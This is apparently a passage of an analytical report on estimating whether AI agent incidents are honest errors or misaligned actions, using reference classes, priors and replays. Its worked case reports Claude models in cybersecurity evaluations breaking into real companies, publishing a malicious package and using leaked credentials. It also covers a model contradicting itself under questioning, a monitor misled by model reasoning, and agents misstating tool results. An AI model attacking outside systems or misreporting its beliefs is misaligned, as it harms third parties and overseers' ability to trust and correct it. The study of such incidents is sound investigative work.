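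A useful reference class consists of cases with the same possible causes of error as the incident. If an agent deleted a folder after setting a variable wrongly, the relevant cases are tasks in which agents ran delete commands through the same harness. A record of chat conversations is almost useless, because a chatbot without access to files cannot make that mistake. If an agent cheated on a faulty test, the relevant cases are tasks with faulty tests, grouped by what the agents had seen. The philosopher James Franklin has proposed a general version of this rule, that a feature belongs in the definition of the class if the outcome varies with it.

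Investigators should also choose the class before they judge the incident. In the configuration-file example, someone who wanted to clear the model could choose the record that gives 5%, and a critic could choose the one that gives 67%, without either of them inventing data. Vaid guarded against such choices by setting each experiment's design, sample size and analysis in a written protocol beforehand, and by having AI readers judge the code without knowing which condition it came from.

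A company could adopt a similar rule for incidents, such as using the record for the type of task if it contains at least 20 look-alike errors, and the record for the whole surface otherwise. Twenty errors are enough to estimate a rate to within roughly half its value. The rule should also cover how to treat red-teaming, so that nobody makes that decision with a particular verdict in mind. If half of OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts came from red-teaming, leaving them out would halve the rate.

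Setting a prior from recorded incidents also requires knowing how much work the agents did overall. METR's collection of agent incidents includes 25 that combined overreach with deception, and 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The agent did not effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs in any of them. These details help an investigator recognise misconduct, but they can't supply a prior, because the incidents were selected and the amount of work they were drawn from is unknown.

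Exposure can also change quickly. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running 5.7 working days' worth of agent work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. An elevenfold rise in suspicious incidents per researcher over those months would leave the rate per hour of agent work unchanged.

A company that investigates many incidents can test its choice of reference class against the cases it later settles. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps to reduce the problem. Suppose a company assigns a 17% probability of misalignment to each of 120 incidents, and logs and re-runs later show that 20 involved misalignment. The average is right, but if only 2 of the 40 incidents in serving code involved misalignment, compared with 18 of the other 80, the rates are 5% and 23%, and the company should use separate classes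 from then on.

This check depends on the settled cases, which may differ from the ones investigators can't settle. The same paper also argues that statistical tools alone cannot solve the problem for an individual case. For example, the next incident in serving code might involve an agent that had just seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The 5% rate would then be a poor guide unless the earlier 40 included agents in the same position.

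## Setting a prior for a new model with a short record

A company's past cases are least useful just after it switches to a new model. The new model has not done enough work for an investigator to estimate how often it makes rare errors, and the long record comes from earlier models, which were weaker and probably made more errors. The investigator can combine the two records but has to decide how much weight to give the old one.

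### What a clean record shows

Suppose a company's earlier models overwrote a protected file by mistake and then reported success once in every 1,000 runs. The new model has not done this in its first 2,000 runs. (These figures are invented.)

A new model that has made no errors in n runs may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n runs is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence, and call this the rule of three.

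After 2,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the new model's error rate is about 0.15%, which is higher than its predecessors' rate of 0.1%. A model with the same error rate as its predecessors would have about a 14% chance of a clean record this long.

The rule also assumes that every run is an independent chance for the error to occur. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the variation between repeated runs of one task from the variation between tasks. If the 2,000 runs were 20 tasks repeated 100 times each, and only one task in 50 can trigger the error, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 could have triggered it, so the clean record would be very weak evidence of a low error rate.

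### Combining the two records

Partial pooling estimates the new model's rate from both records at once. For simple counts, the estimate is

(α + k) ÷ (α + β + n)

where k is the number of errors in the new model's n runs. The old record enters as α errors and β error-free runs, so α + β is the number of runs it counts for. *Hi3+3* (2020), a design for drug trials, uses the same rule to measure how much a prior is worth.

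The old rate of 0.1% fixes the ratio of α to β but not how large they are. Suppose the old record contains 100 errors in 100,000 runs.

| What the old record counts for | α | β | Estimated error rate after 2,000 clean runs | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 runs | 0.5 | 499.5 | 0.02% | 0 to 0.08% |
| 10,000 runs | 10 | 9,990 | 0.083% | 0.045% to 0.13% |
| All 100,000 runs | 100 | 99,900 | 0.098% | 0.082% to 0.11% |

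The estimate is an average of the old and new models' rates, weighted by the number of runs each record counts for. If the old record counts as 500 runs, it supplies a fifth of the 2,500 total. The new model's 2,000 runs were clean, so the estimate is a fifth of the old rate of 0.1%, or 0.02%. If the old record counts in full, the new model's clean record makes almost no difference to the estimate.

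The narrow interval in the last row is misleading. It would be right if the new model had the same error rate as the old ones, but the investigator has good reason to doubt that.

The choice matters less as the new record grows. If the new model later makes 4 errors in 20,000 runs, the first two rows give 0.022% and 0.047%, which differ by a factor of about two, down from four at the start.

### How much to discount old data

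Medical statisticians face the same choice when they add patients from earlier trials to a new one. They often use the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 and which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With simple data, this multiplies the counts of old errors and old error-free runs by that power. A power of 0 discards the old record, and 1 counts it in full. For the 100,000 old runs above, a power of 0.005 gives the 500-run row and 0.1 gives the 10,000-run row.

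The best power depends on how much has changed. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for it:

1/E = 1/N + 2D/d

Here N is the number of old runs, E is the number of runs they should count as, and d is the number of quantities being estimated, which is 1 for a single error rate. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the new rate would predict the old data. If D is zero, E equals N. Otherwise E cannot exceed d/(2D), however long the old record is.

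In the example, the old record counts as at most about 13,000 runs if the true error rate has fallen by a quarter, 2,600 if it has halved and 360 if it has fallen tenfold. Counting it as 10,000 runs is therefore reasonable for someone who expects a modest improvement, and 500 for someone who expects roughly a sixfold one.

The formula is partly circular, since it requires a guess at the change the investigator is trying to estimate. It is also a large-sample approximation, so it is only a rough guide when the borrowed record amounts to half an error. Reznik points out that the result is not very sensitive to the guess, and that an estimate of D within an order of magnitude is good enough. That holds for predicting new runs on average, but an investigator needs the odds for one incident, and those differ fourfold between 0.02% and 0.083%.

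Two of Reznik's other results are easier to apply. The first is that giving full weight to a large old record that no longer fits can be far worse than ignoring it. The second is that discounting the whole record is better than keeping a small part of it at full weight. If the old record has an error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 500 runs from it would contain no errors about 60% of the time, and would otherwise suggest a rate of 0.2% or more. Discounting the whole record to the weight of 500 runs keeps the estimate at 0.1%.

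The new data can also help set the discount. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods that borrow less from old data when it conflicts with new data. In one, the analyst treats the power as unknown and updates it along with the rate. Suppose an investigator initially thinks the 500-run and 10,000-run weights are equally plausible. The probability of 2,000 clean runs is 45% under the 500-run weight and 16% under the 10,000-run weight. After such a record, the 500-run weight is about 73% likely to be the better one, and the combined estimate of the rate is 0.037%.

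This is a reasonable compromise, but the evidence behind it is a single clean record, which favours the lighter weight by less than three to one. Chen and colleagues also quote the US Food and Drug Administration, which allows "down-weighting of earlier data relative to contemporaneous data" in clinical trials. A developer could discount earlier error records in the same way, using a different discount for each kind of error. For example, slips should probably get a heavier discount than misreadings.

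### Pooling across models, surfaces and tasks

The ideal reference class for the overwritten configuration file was this model's serving-code tasks on this surface, but there might be only a few hundred. A hierarchical statistical model can estimate the rate in such a small class from the larger classes around it. It gives each AI model, surface and task type its own effect, estimates all the effects together, and pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average.

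Suppose agents on the coding surface make 2 look-alike errors per 10,000 tasks on average. Serving code has four times the average rate, and the new model makes half as many errors as other models on the tasks they share. If the effects multiply, we would expect 2 × 4 × ½, or 4 errors per 10,000 serving-code tasks. If that expectation counts as 2,000 tasks and the new model has done 500 without an error, the estimate drops to 3.2. (These figures are invented too.)

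The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *HiBayES* as a way to get usable estimates from evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per group. They argue that "flat" models, which treat each group separately, tend to exaggerate differences and produce overconfident conclusions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later used the same software to compare four methods. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results.

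Those tests measured success on benchmarks, where failures are common. Look-alike errors are rarer, and most groups will have none, so the estimates will depend much more on the assumptions.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that before seeing the records, the analyst has no reason to expect one group to have a higher rate than another. Successive models violate this assumption because developers try to make each one better than the last. The analyst can add a trend across releases, which pulls the new model's estimated rate towards the rate the trend predicts instead of the average of its predecessors.

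The groups also have to overlap. Suppose a company ran its old model only in chat and its new model only as a coding agent. If errors are more common now, you can't tell from the records whether the model or the surface is responsible. The software will still print a separate estimate for each, but those estimates will come from the prior. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits one model to nine agent benchmarks, makes this point about groups that share no models or scaffolds (the software around a model, much like a harness). Running the old model on a few hundred of the new coding tasks would create that overlap.

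Even with good overlap, the effects may not multiply, because the new model could be careful in general but bad at serving code. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* therefore includes a separate term for how each model does on each benchmark, and does not assume that this term carries over to a new benchmark. An investigator with no serving-code record for the new model cannot estimate that term, so the 4 in 10,000 figure should have a wide margin of error.

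Errors and misaligned actions need separate estimates throughout, because the odds depend on the ratio between their rates. An analyst who pools them into one rate of "bad outcomes" loses that ratio.

### Choosing a class instead of combining them

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposes picking one reference class and using its rate, as in the comparison of cleanup jobs with other tasks. Cheng compares the choice to fitting a curve to scattered points. A class that is too narrow is like a wiggly curve that passes through every point but predicts new ones badly, and a class that is too broad is like a straight line through points that follow a curve. Cheng argues that courts can use scores such as Akaike's criterion to compare classes.

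Cheng does not claim that this finds the best possible class. In a trial, each side proposes a class, and the court only has to decide which of the two is better. That would also work inside a company if, say, the team that built the agent and the team that reviews incidents each proposed a class before looking at the result.

The proposal is much weaker for rare incidents, because the scores can't separate two classes without enough recorded errors. If agents do two types of task equally often and one type has twice the error rate of the other, Akaike's criterion will usually keep them together until the record holds about 18 errors, split 12 to 6. At 2 look-alike errors per 10,000 tasks, collecting 18 errors takes about 90,000 tasks. For misaligned look-alikes at 0.4 per 10,000, it takes 450,000. A new model will rarely have a record that long, so the criterion will favour the broad class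 even when the narrow one is right.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, a reply to Cheng, Franklin (2010) admits that a class defined by every relevant feature may be too small or even empty. The investigator then has to use wider classes, whose figures may conflict. In an example Franklin borrows, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. He says the general problem of combining such figures is unsolved.

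A hierarchical model gives an answer for the Texan philosopher by assuming how the effects of being Texan and being a philosopher combine. This assumption does little harm when the two wider classes roughly agree, but when they differ as much as Franklin's do, reporting the result for each class is more honest than averaging them.

### How fast a prior goes stale

The old record also becomes less useful as it ages. METR estimated in November 2026 that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If error rates halved at the same pace, a nine-month-old error rate would be too high by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7.

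The 3.6-month halving time is an assumption, because no one has measured how quickly errors that look like misconduct decline. Most of the failures used to estimate time horizons look nothing like misconduct, and even their halving time can be derived from the horizons only if the failure rate is constant within a task. With Hamilton's flatter curve and k at 0.6, doubling the horizon cuts failures on short tasks by a factor of only 1.5, so they would halve about every six months. On OpenAI's research tasks, failures per hour took about seven months to halve.

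The table shows how each pace would change the worked example, where a nine-month-old record gives 2 look-alike errors and 0.4 look-alike misaligned actions per 10,000 tasks. The calculations assume that the rate of misaligned actions has not changed.

| Assumed halving time for errors | Old error rate is too high by | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Errors have not fallen | – | 17% |
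| 7 months | 2.4 times | 33% |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 36% |
| 3.6 months | 5.7 times | 53% |

An unchanged model does not improve over time. The error rate should drop when the company switches to a new model, so the investigator should count both the months and the releases since the record was made.

Measured rates of other unwanted behaviour have not fallen steadily either. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives OpenAI's figures for 20 kinds of behaviour in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released about three months apart, 13 of the 20 became more common, though some only slightly. Misstating or inventing a tool's result rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 responses, while asking for needless confirmation fell from 45 to 18. This is a reason not to assume that error rates fall smoothly, although the figures do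 not count ordinary errors.

Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model. A record can therefore go out of date even if the company never changes the model.

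### Replaying old conversations

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by testing the new model on the old model's conversations before release. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes the old model's last response, has the new model write a replacement, and uses an AI grader to count the bad responses. Its study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. After each release, the researchers could compare the forecast with what the model did in real use.

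OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of 1.5 times. If a behaviour really occurred 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. In one of the worst forecasts, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

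For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's did about as well overall as replay. But replay gave the closer estimate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, because the old rates are then least reliable.

If the forecast rates of errors and misaligned actions are each off by a factor of 1.5, in opposite directions, the odds will be off by a factor of 2.25. A true probability of 17% could then be estimated as anywhere from 8% to 31%.

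The replay result can go into the pooling formula as an old record, but it should count as fewer runs than the developer replayed. Half of the forecasts are off by more than a factor of 1.5, which is about as uncertain as a record with only three errors. A forecast of 2 look-alike errors per 10,000 tasks should therefore count as roughly 3 errors in 15,000 tasks, even if the developer replayed a million. After 2,000 clean runs, the estimate would be 1.8 per 10,000. Forecasts occasionally miss by much more, which is a reason to give the replay result even less weight.

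OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour would appear only six or seven times in 1.3 million messages. Both rates in the worked example are above this threshold, but the real rate of serious misaligned actions may well be below it.

Agents are also harder to replay than chats, because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI replayed 120,000 records of its own staff's coding agents, using another model to imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original record and a copy of the code from that time, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would be chance. For GPT-5.4, the simulated and real rates of misaligned behaviour were similar.

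None of the 20 ChatGPT behaviours is an ordinary file-handling mistake, such as an accidental deletion. To set a prior for suspicious incidents, a developer would have to add honest mistakes that look like misconduct to the list and have the grader judge from the model's reasoning whether the model acted knowingly.

### Reporting a range

Since the weight of the old record is a matter of judgement, one number would hide how much the answer depends on it. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a proposal for evaluating language models, recommends reporting every estimate with an interval. An interval from a single prior is still too narrow here, because it leaves out the doubt about the prior. An investigator could instead work as follows:

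1. Fix the description of the incident and the class of tasks, and leave the incident itself out of both counts, since its cause is still in question.
2. Count look-alike errors and look-alike misaligned actions separately, in the old record and the new one.
3. Choose a light and a heavy weight for the old record, and write down the reasons. If a replay or a trend across releases is available, use it as a further estimate.
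4. Calculate the odds for every combination of weights, including those that treat errors and misaligned actions differently.
5. Multiply each result by the likelihood ratio of any evidence that the description left out, such as re-runs or the model's reasoning.
6. Report the lowest and highest probabilities, and which assumption separates them.

Suppose the 100,000 old runs contain 10 look-alike misaligned actions as well as the 100 look-alike errors, and the new model has shown neither in 2,000 runs. The last two columns add evidence that is 6 times and 100 times more likely under misalignment than under error. (The figures are invented, and the example leaves out bugs and misuse.)

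| Old errors count as | Old misaligned actions count as | Probability of misalignment | With evidence of 6 to 1 | With evidence of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 500 runs | 2% | 13% | 71% |
| 500 runs | 500 runs | 9% | 38% | 91% |
| 10,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 9% | 38% | 91% |
| 500 runs | 10,000 runs | 29% | 71% | 98% |

If the errors and misaligned actions in the old record get the same weight, the probability is 9% whatever that weight is. The new model's clean record lowers both rates by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The range from 2% to 29% comes entirely from uncertainty about whether errors have fallen more or less than misaligned actions.

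If the evidence favors misalignment by 6 to 1, the investigator can only put its probability between 13% and 71%, which is too wide a range to decide the case. At 100 to 1, misalignment is the more likely explanation under every assumption in the table. For a new model, spending a few hours looking for evidence that strong will usually help more than refining the prior.

The company can also check the weights against the next 20,000 runs, in which the 500-run weight predicts about 4 look-alike errors and the 10,000-run weight about 17. After those runs, most of the doubt about errors should be gone. The doubt about misaligned actions will last much longer, because the same weights predict only 0.4 and 1.7 of them.

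## A worked case: four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain incidents involving models too new to have a useful track record. It first mostly blamed the test set-up, then changed its conclusion after running experiments on the models.

The incidents happened in security exercises that an outside partner had built. Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, they got into the systems of real organisations.

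Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the seven runs. It could not find the data on its assigned target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that company instead. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

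The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. After its target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, the model broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to a real company. It stopped when it recognised this.

Anthropic found the fourth incident last, although it happened first, in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command to quit from working. The model then broke into an outsider's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

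### How the verdict changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had false information about their surroundings, they had been told to attack something as part of the exercise, and none of them pursued a goal of its own. The newest model had also stopped by itself, which Anthropic cautiously took as a sign that more advanced models might respond better.

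*Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a model which ends up inside an unrelated company ought to realise that nobody intended this, and that failing to realise it is itself evidence of misalignment. The July report had already conceded part of the point when it said that a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths Mythos 5 went to, that this was no longer an exercise.

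In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the same runs. It found recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, which it also measured in Anthropic's other models. In July, Anthropic had relied on the models' written reasoning, where Mythos 5 regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

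That kind of statement is weak evidence for an innocent explanation. A model that was honestly mistaken would write it, but so would one that had talked itself into the belief or was only professing it. A model's written reasoning also swayed one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

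Despite the new verdict, Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test set-up had cut the exercises off from the internet as planned. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they continued as the evidence grew that the systems were real.

### How rare the incidents were

The first scan covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of runs that included the January incident, so Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training episodes and evaluations unrelated to security. An initial pass of this search picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

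| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the first scan | 3 in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Runs in the first scan | 6 in 141,006 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Runs, out of the transcripts picked out for review | 7 in 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Runs, out of everything in the second scan | 7 in 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The second and fourth rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same events. About 98% of the transcripts in the largest total showed no sign of internet access, so in most of them the model had no chance to cause an incident like these. Even the first scan included any run in which access seemed possible.

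A better denominator would be the number of runs in which the model had internet access and no legitimate way left to finish the task. The rate would then be much higher, as it was for Mythos 5 in the UK institute's tests with live internet access (21%).

The scans counted break-ins whatever their cause, so none of these figures is a rate of look-alike errors. Six runs in 141,006 is 0.43 per 10,000, which happens to be close to the 0.4 misaligned look-alikes in the worked example. But it can't be used as the misaligned rate without assuming that all six runs were misaligned, or as the error rate without assuming that none were. The four Opus 4.7 runs also shared the same faulty exercise and coincidence of names, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

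### Testing the judgement itself

The innocent explanation for Mythos 5 was that it could not tell the real internet from a simulated one. To test this, Anthropic took each tool output from the run, meaning the result of a command or a web page the model opened, and showed it in isolation to a separate copy of Mythos 5. It asked the copy whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system.

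The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real after only three actions, or 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% of actions, and after the remaining 27% it did not address whether the evidence was real.

This test measures the model's ability to make the judgement that the excuse depends on. An error rate for security exercises, or for Mythos 5 in general, would have estimated that ability indirectly. The test also avoids disputes about the reference class, because every question comes from the incident.

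However, the assessment reports no matching test with outputs from a simulation. If Mythos 5 would also label 70% of those outputs real, then the 79% mostly reflects a tendency to answer "real", and each "real" answer favours a real system by only about 1.1 to 1. If it would label 10% of them real, the ratio is about 8 to 1, and the model is good at distinguishing real systems from simulations.

The copies also had less reason to suspect a simulation, since they saw each output without the earlier context. During the run, the prompt's statement that there was no internet access gave the model good reason at first to discount signs of a real system. As an invented example, suppose this statement made the model 99% sure that everything was simulated, and each sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would then raise the probability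 of a real system from 1% to 56%. Signs within one run are not independent, because a very thorough replica would produce all of them, so a careful model would need more than seven, but this run went on for almost 1,900 actions.

It also matters that someone asked the copies, because a person can know the answer to a question that never occurs to them. Here the question did occur to Mythos 5, which reasoned early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. The present date could look suspicious to a model whose training data ended earlier, so that step may have been an honest mistake. But the model never went back and properly tested whether it was in a simulation.

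Even allowing for the missing control, the result makes it much less likely that the model could not tell. The result does not rule out that the model was able to read the signs but misread them in context without noticing.

Investigators could test other excuses in the same way. For the deleted results.csv, they could show fresh copies of the agent the user's instruction and the delete command, and ask whether the command would break the instruction, mixing in harmless commands as a control. If the copies nearly always judged both kinds of command correctly, ignorance of what the command did would be a poor explanation. They could then add the original context back in stages, first the prompt and then the agent's earlier conclusions, to find out at which stage the copies' judgement changed.

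### Changing the evidence

Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 run from chosen points with altered evidence, a method it calls resampling. One set of replays started just before the model committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, whether it saw those signs, signs of a simulation, or no added evidence.

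If the model acted because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. It didn't, which is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding.

A blunter change did work, which was to add a line stating that the system was live on the public internet. With that line, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of Anthropic's replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is easier to explain if the model had been misreading the evidence than if it had known all along that the system was live. A model that knew might still have stopped because it no longer had an excuse.

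Reminders of the permitted scope quickly lost their effect. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth, and suspects that a model's recent actions give it a kind of momentum. Such momentum would also help explain how a model could misread evidence for hours without meaning to.

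The model's answers to questions also changed during the run. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although the evidence that they might had grown stronger. It acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read (27%, compared with 13%). Anthropic describes that effect as small.

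When the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. These contradictions mean that at least some of its answers were not honest reports of what it believed, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone in its reasoning.

Interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity, gave some sign that the model had doubts it didn't express. Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, there were 44 for which one tool produced a description of the surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false descriptions.

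Anthropic gives several other reasons for caution:

- The edited evidence and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment.
- Replays begin partway through a run, so some of the bad behaviour may just continue what the model had already started.
- The wording of a question changes the model's answer.
- AI graders classified most of the results, and staff could not check them all.

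Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The detailed evidence about Mythos 5 comes from a single run, so it cannot show how often the model reasons like this elsewhere.

### Three models and the argument from capability

Anthropic studied three of the four models in depth. The early version of Opus 4.6 got only a preliminary assessment.

| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
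|---|---|---|---|
| What it said about its target | Real, but part of the exercise | Simulated | Simulated at first, later real |
| Outputs read as real in isolation, and during the run | – | 79% and 1% | 66% and 31% |
| What made it hold back in replays | Signs that it lacked permission | A plain statement that the system was real, or a fresh reminder of the scope | A statement in its own reasoning that the setting was real |
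| Response when questioned | Conceded that it had no permission | Contradicted itself | Conceded at least some bias every time |

The two percentages for the internal model cover only the period when it was working out whether the internet was real, so they are not directly comparable with those for Mythos 5.

The July report had singled out Opus 4.7 as the only model that kept attacking after learning that its target was probably real. The September assessment expressed most concern about Mythos 5, because Opus 4.7 turned out to have a more specific misunderstanding. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which Opus 4.7 touched the real system fell from 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of those it only read data. Proof that the company was real did not have a similar effect. This is consistent with Opus 4.7 having read its permission too broadly, although it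 was reckless not to check. Only 1.5% of replays included any question about who owned the system or had authorised the attack.

Even a very capable model can repeatedly mistake the real internet for a replica while trying to avoid that mistake. The internal model spent about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on whether the internet was real, ran tests, and reached the wrong answer. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays. Its reading of the evidence was also biased, but it looked into the question, admitted the bias and eventually stopped.

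The stop, which was the July report's most hopeful piece of evidence, was partly luck. In replays starting when the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If instead the same disposition carried through every stretch, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

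The internal model was much more likely to stop when Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty. In another replay with that instruction, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. The version of Opus 4.6 that kept trying to abandon its task might have done the same if its command to quit had worked. For these two models, being unable to quit explains part of the behaviour that might otherwise be attributed to a wish to attack outsiders.

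Capability was also a poor guide to which models would decline when Anthropic put other models into the same situations. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 always declined to proceed, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. At the point where the internal model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Each model was continuing another model's work for a single turn, so these figures don't predict what it would do if it started the task itself. But they show that a model can be more cautious than others in one situation and less cautious in another.

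Training also matters. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without some early alignment exercises, a choice it now regards as a mistake. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes a later test called Siren, which gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The newest models did best, as they had in the earlier sandbox tests. Mythos 5 misused resources outside the permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

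High capability therefore makes some innocent explanations less believable, and a direct test can show which ones. It doesn't establish intent, because a model that could have understood its situation may still not have understood it.

### Independent findings

Almost all of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models. In September Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, for an initial eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees free to share confidential information.

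By late November, METR had listed no report on the incidents among its published updates. Two other METR reviews from that autumn could be mistaken for a report on them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report Anthropic had written, under terms that let the company veto publication. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is also separate from its investigation of the incidents.

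The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The nearest independent check so far is the UK institute's replay of its own incident, in which Mythos 5 also carried on despite repeated statements that its target was a real person. This result supports the finding of recklessness, but it comes from a different incident and provides little evidence about what the model believed in this one.

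### The odds for Mythos 5

With only two explanations, error and misaligned action, the calculation would hide the main difficulty. At least three explanations fit the Mythos 5 run:

- It could not tell that the internet was real.
- It could tell, but misled itself without noticing.
- It knew that its target was probably real and carried on.

Only the last is a misaligned action. We can't take starting weights for the three from the scans, which count incidents of every kind. The system card for Mythos 5 gives some reason not to set the last weight too low. Anthropic reported there that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. But the passage doesn't include a rate that we could compare with the rate of honest mistakes, so the starting weights below are assumptions.

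| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights for "could not tell", "misled itself" and "knew" | From 60 : 30 : 10 to 30 : 40 : 30 | Assumption |
| Outputs read as real in isolation, and during the run | 79% and 1% | Evidence |
| What this does to "could not tell" | Divides its weight by 2 to 10 | Assumption, wide because there was no control |
| Extra signs of a real system changed what the model said but not what it did | 11% to 88%, with actions steady at about 45% | Evidence |
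| What this does to "knew" | Multiplies its weight by 1.5 to 3 | Assumption |
| A plain statement that the system was real stopped the original plan | Every replay | Evidence |
| What this does to "knew" | Divides its weight by 1.5 to 4 | Assumption |

With the lower starting weight for "knew" and the reading of the evidence most favourable to the model, "could not tell" falls from 60 to 30, "misled itself" stays at 30, and "knew" rises from 10 to 15 and then falls to 3.75. The probability that the model knew is then 3.75 out of 63.75, or 6%.

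| Starting weights | Reading of the evidence | Could not tell | Misled itself | Knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 : 30 : 10 | Most favourable to the model | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 60 : 30 : 10 | Least favourable | 11% | 54% | 36% |
| 30 : 40 : 30 | Most favourable | 23% | 60% | 17% |
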